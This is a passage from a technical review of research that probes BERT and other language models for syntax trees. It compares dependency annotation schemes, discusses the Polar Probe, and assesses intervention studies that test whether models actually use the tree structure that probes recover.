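The 3.8-point drop in English is about a quarter of the 15.4 points that the parser-style probe lost on invented words. The two studies used the same English treebank but different models, probes and scores. Still, a gap this large suggests that the parser-style probe lost most of those 15.4 points because the invented words were unfamiliar. Even the 3.8 points may overstate the role of meaning, since about a fifth of the sampled English sentences seemed ungrammatical to the annotators.

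In a further test, Arps and colleagues replaced words without considering their heads or dependents. The probes did worse on these sentences than on nonsense sentences whose replacements took both into account. The probes may therefore rely on information about what kinds of dependents a word takes, although the cruder method also produces more ungrammatical sentences.

So meaning helps the probe, but probably not very much. But the results on nonsense sentences don't rule out explanations based on word order. The replacements keep every part of speech in its place, so a rule such as "link 'the' to the next noun" works as well on nonsense as on newspaper text.

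### Which tree is the right one?

The gold tree also depends on a theory of grammar. In the Stanford scheme, which Hewitt and Manning used, "to" depends on "keys" and "cabinet" depends on "to". Universal Dependencies (UD), the scheme in most later studies, attaches "cabinet" to "keys" directly:

```
rattle
  keys
    The
    cabinet
      to
      the
```

The two trees share four of their five links. The Stanford tree links keys–to where the UD tree links keys–cabinet. This difference changes the tree distance for nine of the 15 word pairs by one step each. A probe that reproduced the Stanford tree perfectly would score 80% against the UD tree.

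The designers of UD wanted sentences in different languages to have similar trees. Where English uses a preposition, another language may use an ending on the noun, and linking content words directly makes the two trees more alike. A variant called Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) makes a preposition the head of its phrase, as the Stanford scheme does, and also makes an auxiliary the head of its clause. In "The keys will rattle", the root is "will" under SUD and "rattle" under UD.

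Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained the structural probe on both kinds of tree for 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and ELMo. They also combined the distance and depth probes to produce a valid tree. In any pair of words, only the one with the smaller predicted depth can be the head, and an algorithm then finds the complete tree with the lowest total distance.

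On average, multilingual BERT fitted UD better than SUD. The share of words with the correct head was 3 points higher for UD at layer 7, and 4 points higher when the probe used a weighted average of all the layers. The lead varied greatly between languages. It was 10 points or more for Italian and Japanese in the best layers, but smaller for Russian (71 with UD and 69 with SUD) and Chinese (51 and 46).

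Kulmizev and colleagues name Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish as exceptions that fit SUD better, mainly in the lowest and highest layers. This is hard to reconcile with their overall BERT scores for Turkish, which are 52 with UD and 43 with SUD.

### Does BERT fit UD, or does the probe fit shallow trees?

The two schemes produce trees of different shapes. These are averages over the 13 languages, where height is the number of links from the root to the deepest word:

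| | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a link, in words | 3.14 | 3.00 |
| Height of the tree | 4.20 | 5.91 |
| Links that directly join nouns or verbs | 32% | 22% |

Probes do worse on longer links, so link length alone would favour SUD, but tree height seems to matter more. UD's advantage tends to be larger in languages whose trees grow more in height from UD to SUD, with a correlation of 0.82 across the languages. Basque, Finnish and Turkish express many relations through word endings and have few prepositions or similar words, so their trees differ less between the schemes.

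The probe itself could explain this result. Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers on both schemes, and these found the correct head almost equally often (89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD), so SUD trees are not harder to learn in general. But they are taller and have a wider range of distances, which a single linear map may have more trouble fitting.

The results from different layers are some evidence against the idea that tree height matters only because of the probe. UD's advantage appears only from layer 3 of BERT onwards. The trees have the same heights for every layer, so if the idea were right, UD should also lead in the lowest layers, unless the scores there are too low for a difference to show. Probing an untrained BERT with both schemes would help settle the question.

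Meaning may also explain UD's lead. UD has more links between content words, such as keys–cabinet, and these words are often related in meaning as well as grammar. If BERT places words with related meanings close together, UD trees will be easier to recover. Arps and colleagues' method could test this, because UD's lead should shrink on nonsense sentences if meaning is responsible.

Buder-Gröndahl found that perturbed masking, which doesn't learn from gold trees, often attached prepositions in the Stanford way, unlike the trained probe. He used English BERT-base instead of the multilingual model, but the contrast makes it hard to say that BERT itself follows UD.

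### The type and direction of links

The structural probe leaves out two things that every dependency grammar includes, the direction of each link and its type. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, introduced the Polar Probe to recover both. It has a single matrix B, like the structural probe, and trains on the structural probe's loss plus ten times an angular loss:

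average over pairs of links of [cos(Bs, Bs′) − same(s, s′)]²

Here s is the difference between the vectors of two linked words, s′ is the same difference for another link, and same(s, s′) is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. Training therefore makes all subject links point the same way, at right angles to links of other types, such as object links. The probe assigns a new link the type whose average direction lies closest to the link's own line. Whether the link points along that direction or against it shows which of the two words is the head.

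At layer 16 of BERT-large, the Polar Probe correctly identified the words, direction and type of 70.2% of links. It scored well below that on two much larger left-to-right models, Llama-2-7B (62.9%) and Mistral-7B (60.6%). Its UUAS, which ignores direction and type, matched the structural probe's. The paper says that the Polar Probe nearly doubles the structural probe's score on labelled links, but this comparison means little because the structural probe is never trained on labels.

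The more useful comparison is with the raw vectors. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two links of the same type are closer in direction than two links of different types:

| Method | Same-type links closer in direction (%) |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95 |
| Raw vectors | 80 |
| Structural probe | 74 |
| Polar Probe on an untrained model | 50 (chance) |

Raw vectors do well without any training on trees. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest this is because words of the same part of speech cluster together. If articles lie in one region and nouns in another, every difference between an article and its noun will point roughly the same way. Parts of speech could therefore explain much of the Polar Probe's success with link types. Arps and colleagues found that link types are easier to predict from the words alone than the links themselves are. The untrained model doesn't rule out this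 explanation, since its word vectors are random too. Probing BERT's input vectors would have been a stronger control.

The two parts of the Polar Probe's loss also conflict, because links of one type can't all point in exactly the same direction without distorting some distances. The conflict is worse in the UD tree for "The keys to the cabinet rattle", where the two nouns are linked. If both articles were offset from their nouns in the same way, the articles would be at distance 1 from each other instead of 3, and would look linked too.

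In a set of 100 artificial sentences, the words of the main clause kept almost the same arrangement in the probe's space whether the clause stood alone ("The book fascinates my teacher") or had a relative clause in the middle ("The book that the boy reads fascinates my teacher"). The relative clause separated "book" from "fascinates" in the sentence but didn't move them much in the probe's space, as expected if the space reflects the syntax tree. This observation comes from inspecting a two-dimensional picture, and the probe was trained on gold trees.

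### Trees from generative grammar

Dependency trees are simple by the standards of theoretical linguistics. Generative grammar, the tradition Chomsky founded, groups words into phrases and often adds silent elements, so its trees have many more nodes than the sentence has words. Even the plain phrase-structure trees of the Penn Treebank contain more groupings than dependency trees. For example, "the keys" is a phrase, but no word in either dependency tree has exactly those two words beneath it. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* finds that the Penn Treebank's phrase-structure trees contain 97% of the groupings in the dependency trees, while the dependency trees contain only 54% of the groupings in the phrase-structure trees.

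Silent elements are difficult to probe because BERT has no vectors for them. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by training a structural probe on dependency trees and applying it to pairs of sentences that only generative grammar treats differently:

- They seemed to annoy him.
- They wanted to annoy him.

The dependency trees are identical. Kennedy adopts a generative analysis in which "wanted" introduces a larger clause with a silent subject, so "They" should be further from "annoy" in the sentence with "wanted". In tests on BERT and three other kinds of model, distances between content words differed as this analysis predicts, but distances to the word "to" did not.

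Kennedy used more than 33,000 sentences, but they contain only six verbs like "seem" and six like "want". The two groups also differ in meaning. The subject of "want to annoy" takes part in both the wanting and the annoying, whereas the subject of "seem to annoy" takes part only in the annoying. The probe may be responding to this difference, which generative grammarians try to explain but which isn't specific to their theory.

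### Distances inside a clause

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (May 2026) applied the same strategy to the Minimalist Program, a more recent version of Chomsky's theory. In this theory, a phase is a stretch of structure that closes once it is complete, leaving only its edge accessible to the rest of the sentence. In "What did she think he ate?", "what" starts as the object of "ate" and moves to the front, crossing phase boundaries.

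The researchers built 1,000 sets of three questions and probed 13 left-to-right models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. BERT wasn't among them. The last two columns show how the predicted distances compare with those in the "see" question:

| Question | Phases crossed | "what" to "him"/"he" | "him"/"he" to "eat"/"ate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | – | – |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | Longer in most models | Longer |
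| What did she think he ate? | 3 | Longer | Shorter |

The final column shows the main result. Compared with the "see" question, the embedded subject and verb are closer together in the "think" question and further apart in the "expect" question, in all 13 models and at most layers. Most of these differences are between 0.1 and 0.3, on distances of 2 to 3. Linear distance could explain the increase in the "expect" question, where "to" separates "him" from "eat", but not the decrease in the "think" question, where the subject and verb are adjacent, as they are in the "see" question.

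Phase theory alone doesn't predict the decrease either, because it describes how sentences are built, not how vectors are arranged. The researchers also assume that a model represents words as closer together when they are in the same completed phase. "He" and "ate" share a complete clause of their own, unlike "him" and "eat". The researchers describe this as one possible account. When they used "expect" in both kinds of sentence ("What did she expect he ate?"), "he" and "ate" were still closer together than "him" and "eat".

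The researchers argue that dependency distance can't explain the pattern, because the embedded subject and verb are always one link apart. But that distance depends on the annotation. Universal Dependencies (UD) usually treats "him" in "expect him to eat" as the object of "expect", which puts "him" two links from "eat", while "he" is one link from "ate". The researchers recognise that some analyses attach "him" to the main verb, but reply that it matters only that the distance is constant. They checked this with an automatic parser that follows a Stanford-style scheme, whereas the probe was trained on a UD treebank. If that treebank attaches "him" to the main verb, training should lead the probe to place "he" closer to "ate" than "him" is to "eat".

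This simpler explanation doesn't work for "what". By the same count, "what" is two links from "he" and three from "him", yet the probes put it further from "he" than from "him".

The researchers also swapped the main verb's internal vector between sentences without changing the words, for example replacing the vector for "expect" with the one for "think". In eight of the 13 models, both distances moved in the directions that phase theory predicts, whichever way the swap went. The main verb therefore influences how these models represent the embedded clause. But the same shifts would occur if "think" simply made "him" look more like a subject. The experiment also measured only probe distances, not which words the models would predict.

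### One hierarchy, several theories

The same vectors can give some support to different theories of grammar because the theories overlap so much. All of them link "keys" to "rattle" across the words in between and treat "to the cabinet" as a unit inside a larger phrase. A model that captured only this shared structure would score well against any of them. A good score against several theories is therefore some evidence for hierarchy, but less than it appears, because each score partly measures the same structure as the others.

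The probe evidence is much weaker support for any one theory of grammar. Kulmizev and colleagues trained a new matrix for each scheme, so each matrix learned to extract the distances its own scheme requires. Kennedy's method is better in this respect because the probe never learns from generative trees, so any sign of them must come from elsewhere. However, its results show only that the vectors differ between two kinds of sentence, and grammar, meaning and the form of a pronoun can all produce such a difference.

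Buder-Gröndahl, in *Linguistic representations in large language models*, raises the more basic problem that it isn't clear how to interpret the claim that a model represents a linguistic structure such as a dependency graph. In "keys to the cabinet", for example, the Stanford scheme links keys–to and to–cabinet, while UD links keys–cabinet and to–cabinet. BERT's vectors could place "keys", "to" and "cabinet" equally close together, but a tree can't contain a loop, so the spanning tree must leave out one of the three links. The probe would then return either scheme's analysis, or neither, depending on small differences in distance. Such vectors could still separate the phrase from the verb "rattle" and so be hierarchical without containing the tree of any particular theory.

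Lin and colleagues' approach to the walrus sentences suggests a way to test this. Researchers could train the probe only on word pairs that have the same distance in both schemes, such as "keys" and "rattle", and then examine the distances it predicts among "keys", "to" and "cabinet". This training would not favour either scheme, so if the predicted distances consistently matched one scheme on new sentences, that would be better evidence than a small difference in accuracy between probes trained separately on each scheme.

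## Does BERT use the tree structure that the probe finds?

Most probe results would look the same even if BERT computed a sentence's tree and never used it. To test whether BERT uses the tree, researchers change the tree information in its vectors and check whether its predictions change as grammar requires.

### How readable information can go unused

The vectors at one layer affect BERT's predictions only through what the later layers compute from them. If those layers don't use some direction in the vectors, changing the vectors along that direction won't change the output, even if a probe can easily recover information from it.

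The probe could find a tree that BERT doesn't use if BERT stores parts of speech and rough positions for other purposes, and only the probe combines them into tree-like distances. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding by Ravichander and colleagues that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them.

An intervention has three steps:

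1. Run a sentence through BERT up to some layer.
2. Change the vectors there so that the probe would give a different answer.
3. Run the remaining layers on the changed vectors and compare the new predictions with the original ones.

In "The keys to the cabinet ___", an edit that makes "cabinet" the subject should make "rattles" more likely. But an edit that merely damages the vectors could also cause some of these errors, so one edit on its own is hard to interpret.

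### Moving a sentence from one tree to another

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences with two grammatical readings. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the blank could be "was" or "were". The last two columns give the usual tree distances:

| Reading | Verb | boy–falling | dog–falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman saw the boy, and the dog was falling | was | 2 | 1 |
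| The woman saw that the boy and the dog were falling | were | 1 | 2 |

They used a version of BERT-large and trained four probes on each layer: the depth probe, the structural probe, and two distance probes with extra nonlinear layers. They then froze the probe and adjusted the vectors instead. Starting from BERT's own vectors z, they repeatedly took a small step

z′ ← z′ − η ∇L(p(z′), s′)

where p(z′) is the probe's output, s′ is the chosen tree, L is the mismatch between them and η is the step size. They stopped once 5,000 steps had brought no improvement, and ran the remaining layers on the result.

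A second set of sentences included "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". An adverb such as "immediately" makes the vet the one who ran, while "she" makes the vet the one the dog scratched. With the three-layer distance probe, the edits changed BERT's predictions in the right direction over a wide range of layers:

| Blank | Sentences | Edit towards the first option made it more likely | The two edits had different effects |
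|---|---|---|---|
| "were" or "was" | 243 | Layers 6–14, among others | Layers 4–21 |
| Adverb or noun | 60 | Layers 4–13 | Layers 5–19 |

The linear structural probe also worked, but less well. The depth probe predicted depth accurately but had no consistent effect. Tucker and colleagues conclude that BERT uses something like tree distance when it fills in blanks.

General damage to the vectors can't easily explain this result. Both edits start from the same sentence and use the same procedure, yet one favours "were" and the other "was".

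A harder objection to answer is that the procedure can change anything the probe responds to, including the vector of the blank. If the probe has learned that plural verbs often go with two joined nouns, the easiest way to produce the second tree may be to make the blank look plural. BERT would then predict "were" because of the information about grammatical number, without using the distances. The same could happen with the adverbs and nouns, since a word's part of speech is a strong clue to the tree around it.

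The method failed on a BERT that had been fine-tuned to answer questions. One test sentence was "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", with a question about who was desperate. The answer depends on whether the relative clause describes both groups or only the men. The edits changed the probe's tree as intended, but the model's answer depended more on which layer the researchers edited than on which tree they chose. They took this as a sign, though not proof, that the question-answering model doesn't use the structure.

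### When vectors contain the same information twice

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, offered another explanation for the failure. Suppose each vector contains two copies of the tree information, and BERT's later layers read the first copy while the probe reads the second. An edit based on the probe would change only the second copy, so BERT's answer would stay the same, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use the tree.

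They checked for duplication in layer 4 of BERT-base by splitting each vector into two halves of 384 numbers. They then used a neural network to estimate how much information each half and the whole vector contain about a word's depth in the tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats for the first half, 2.6 for the second and 2.7 for the whole vector (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the halves contained separate information, the estimate for the whole vector would be about 4.8 nats. The second half alone therefore contains nearly all of the full vector's information about depth.

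They solved this by training the probes with dropout, which randomly zeroes values. This often removes one copy, so a probe has to learn to use both. They turned dropout off when they made the edits.

Edits made with these probes did change the question-answering BERT's answer probabilities. For prompts like "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", edits at layer 2 shifted the probabilities by at most 2% with an ordinary distance probe, but by roughly 20% with a dropout rate of 0.5. Effects were smaller for relative clauses and for sentences like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". Adding dropout also made the depth probe work in the blank-filling BERT.

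Dropout made the probes less accurate at predicting trees but made the edits more effective. The most accurate probe therefore may not be the one that best identifies what BERT uses.

Tucker and colleagues also used the edits to improve the question-answering model. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", the singular verb "was" shows that the cabinet is green, not the keys. Moving the layer-4 vectors towards the correct tree made the model's answers more accurate on 288 prompts of this kind. Edits that only damaged the vectors wouldn't normally improve the answers, so this is good evidence that the later layers can use the edited information. But the researchers supplied the correct tree, so the gain doesn't show that BERT would have found and used it unaided.

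The edits had no effect on two versions of BERT that were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ambiguous sentences, both versions always judged that the second sentence followed, and no edit moved the probabilities by more than 1%. On sentences like "The doctor near the actor danced", where it doesn't follow that the actor danced, one version was right half the time and the other 99% of the time. Edits towards the correct tree didn't significantly change either score, but the second version had almost no room to improve, so only the first version's result is informative. Whether BERT uses the tree may therefore depend on what it has been fine-tuned to do.

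### Deleting a property

Elazar and colleagues deleted information instead of changing it. To remove a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, removed the directions the classifier used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

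They applied this to the last layer of BERT-base and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In one condition BERT could see the word, and in the other a blank marker hid it, as in training. Each pair of figures gives accuracy after removing the property, then after removing random directions:

| Property removed | Word visible (%) | Word hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 57–58 |
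| Type of link to the word's head | 7.1 / 12.3 | 4.7 / 4.7 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 61.9 / 89.7 | 33.3 / 54.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 94.2 / 93.8 | 56.9 / 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 94.3 / 93.9 | 56.2 / 57.3 |

The result for part of speech is convincing. Removing part-of-speech information lowered performance far more than removing random directions did, and performance recovered fully when the researchers added the correct labels back and trained the model to use them. The drop was largest for function words. With the word hidden, accuracy on words such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

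Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words, but their figures offer little support for this. With the word visible, their procedure removed 738 of the vector's 768 directions, which would ruin almost any prediction. With the word hidden, it nominally removed 820, more than the vector has, so nothing remained and the random control had to give the same score. Adding the correct link types back restored accuracy to only 20%, so the procedure had also deleted much other information.

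Phrase boundaries bear more directly on whether BERT uses trees. A linear classifier identified the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, but deleting this information from the last layer made almost no difference to word prediction. BERT may still use the boundaries in earlier layers, since only the word-prediction step follows the last one. When the researchers deleted the boundaries from earlier layers, with the word hidden, the largest effects were in layers 5 to 7, although the effect for phrase starts was small.

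The study found that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what BERT depends on. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from six properties and the study removed a different number of directions for each.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tests this more precisely. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause, so it should be "is", to agree with "skater". If BERT treated the blank as part of the clause, it should be more likely to predict "are", to agree with "officers".

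They first found eight directions in BERT's vectors that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The training sentences made the two groups hard to tell apart by word or position alone. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the verbs were in the past tense, which has the same singular and plural form for most English verbs, so the directions were unlikely to encode grammatical number.

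They then split the blank's vector into a part r that lies along these directions and a remainder n. If the classifiers correctly place the blank outside the clause, the two edited vectors are

h_inside = n − 4r and h_outside = n + 4r

The first reverses the clause information and the second exaggerates it. If one of the eight directions initially gives the wrong answer, its signs are swapped.

Before any edit, BERT-base gave the wrong verb a probability of 8%, counting only "is" and "are". The table gives the largest change for each edit, averaged over five types of relative clause:

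| Edit | Layer | Change in probability of the wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the clause (incorrect) | 7 | +14 points |
| Outside the clause (correct) | 6 | −2 points |
| Outside, for sentences that BERT first got wrong | 6 | −16 points |

The second edit couldn't improve BERT's predictions much because they were usually right already. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause. Ten random sets of directions didn't produce the predicted pattern. Directions found with one type of relative clause also worked on the other types, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT has a partly general representation of relative clauses.

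Only edits in layers 5 to 8 changed the verb in the predicted way, although a classifier could tell inside from outside with more than 90% accuracy in every layer above the input. Ravfogel and colleagues present this as a case where a probe finds information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. But they changed only the blank's vector, so edits to early layers may have failed because later layers restored the missing information from the other words. Elazar and colleagues observed such a recovery when they deleted part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible. Probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy.

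In BERT-large, the edits worked in layers 12 to 17 of 24. In smaller versions of BERT, random directions also caused larger changes. In the smallest version, which has two layers, no edit had the predicted effect beyond that of random directions.

These results are the clearest evidence that BERT uses hierarchical information to choose a verb. However, as in Lin and colleagues' auxiliary task, BERT would only need to mark words as inside or outside a relative clause, not represent a whole tree.

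### Side effects of editing vectors

Any edit to a vector could also remove information that researchers meant to keep, or produce a vector unlike any that BERT normally computes. BERT's response to such a vector may reveal little about how it processes ordinary sentences.

Ravfogel and colleagues' main results come from edits that make the clause component four times as large. They found similar trends at other strengths, including when they reversed the component exactly without enlarging it. At a strength of eight, errors also rose somewhat in sentences that the edit shouldn't affect, and Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the vectors had moved too far from their normal range. Tucker and colleagues suspected abnormal vectors in the question-answering experiment too, where the probes with the most dropout became less helpful when the edits went furthest. Ravfogel and colleagues consider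 their own method easier to control because a single number sets the size of the change.

Random directions are a fairly weak control for side effects, because editing a random direction may affect BERT less than editing one that reveals any linguistic property. A stronger control would be to edit a property that a probe can read equally well but that should not influence the verb.

In "The keys to the cabinet ___", researchers could move the blank closer to "cabinet" and further from "keys" in the structural probe's space. As a control, they could make an equally large edit in the space of a probe for linear distance. If only the first edit made the singular verb "rattles" more likely, word order or general damage could not easily explain the result.

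### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If models rely on the trees that probes find, models with higher probe scores might make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested this in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Christopher Manning, who helped create the structural probe, co-wrote the study.

The grammar test was BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair consists of a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The researchers measured each model's UUAS on the grammatical sentences and fitted a straight line:

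BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × UUAS

The slope β₁ was 0.133, so a UUAS 10 points higher went with a BLiMP accuracy only 1.3 points higher. The relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117) and accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models. With only 32 models, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.30, so a modest relationship is still possible. For subject–verb agreement, where the tree should matter a lot, the slope was slightly negative and also not significant.

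The only significant result among BLiMP's 13 grammatical topics was for words like "themselves", which must agree with the noun they refer to. Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe for the similarity of word meanings, which ignored syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* also compared the probe with the model's behavior on individual sentences. For "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", it checked whether the probe linked "prints" to "aggravate" and whether the model scored "aggravate" above "aggravates". In three of the four difficult sets it examined this way, the two results disagreed for 40% to 60% of the pairs in most models, compared with 50% for two unrelated coin tosses.

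The 32 models included BERT's close relatives RoBERTa and ELECTRA, but not BERT itself. Even for those two, comparing models can't show whether any one of them uses its tree, and the study included no interventions. Every model might have enough structure for BLiMP's short sentences, so that a more accurate tree brings no further benefit. UUAS also penalises a model whose trees follow different conventions, though this needn't affect its grammar.

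It does undermine one common inference, that a model with a higher UUAS is better at grammar. BERT-base beat the much larger GPT-J on UUAS in Vigneaux and colleagues' comparison, but that is weak evidence about which of them makes fewer mistakes. The sentence-level results are more relevant to BERT. If BERT also chose the right verb about as often whether or not the probe found the subject, then either the probe would be missing links that BERT represents, or BERT would be choosing the verb in some other way.

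A model might also represent whether a sentence is grammatical without storing its tree in a form that can be read out. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, subtracted the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones. The resulting direction separated new grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in a wide range of the 25 left-to-right models they tested, and it also worked on many grammatical topics outside its training data. This is again a probe result, so it doesn't show that the models use that direction when they predict words.

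### Does it matter when the tree appears?

*Derivational Probing* found that links inside phrases appear in lower layers of BERT than links to the main verb, and related this order to BERT's mistakes. It used 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". It scored each sentence by hiding each token in turn and combining the probabilities that BERT gave to the original tokens.

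BERT-base preferred the grammatical sentence in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. In BERT-base, the links between the main verb and its direct dependents tended to appear earlier in the pairs the model got wrong than in those it got right, while in BERT-large they appeared later. The study infers that there is a best time, neither too early nor too late, to connect the parts of a sentence.

This conclusion rests on only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two sets point in opposite directions. The error bars show how much the results vary when the probe is retrained, so they don't reflect the small number of failures.

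The two failures that the study illustrates are also puzzling. One is "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", and the other has "senators" instead of "consultants". Both nouns are plural in each sentence, so a model that mistook "architects" for the subject would still choose "avoid". A problem with the tree therefore probably did not cause these two errors. The scoring method may be responsible, since it adds up probabilities for every word, not just the verb.

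In GPT-2, a left-to-right model, the two kinds of link appeared at about the same depth. The bottom-up pattern may therefore be specific to models like BERT that can use the whole sentence at once. The study doesn't show that the order in which the links appear affects agreement, because it didn't alter the layer at which any link appeared.

### How much of the research is causal?

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) systematically reviews 337 articles on syntax in Transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Only 19% of the articles used interventions, and the rest were purely observational. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review's database, and BERT and its variants for 58%. So there is fairly little causal work on BERT, even though researchers have studied it heavily.

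Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information. Of 140 studies that examined a model's internal workings, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. The second figure doesn't measure whether models use syntax, because it counts what each study concluded about the presence of syntax and includes observational work. Studies with positive results are also more likely to be published, as Graichen and colleagues acknowledge.

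They had hoped to combine the findings about mechanisms, but after they sorted the studies by method and grammatical topic, the groups were too small and varied. In the experiments on BERT, for example, Tucker and colleagues edited whole trees, Elazar and colleagues deleted labels, and Ravfogel and colleagues moved a verb across a clause boundary. Because these experiments changed different things, their results can all be right without confirming one another.

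Newer experiments on other models also have mixed results. Lin and colleagues found that BERT's attention only weakly favours a verb's subject, but some models have attention heads that consistently connect verbs to their subjects. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) forced such heads to attend to a different noun, to see whether the model would continue the sentence as if that noun were the subject. This had a significantly stronger effect than making the same change to other heads, but only on one of the study's two measures.

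*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tested whether the effects of editing vectors in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, depend on sentence structure or only on word order. In five of eight comparisons, the results were close to what a purely structural representation would produce. In the other three, edits also had sizeable effects where such a representation would produce none.
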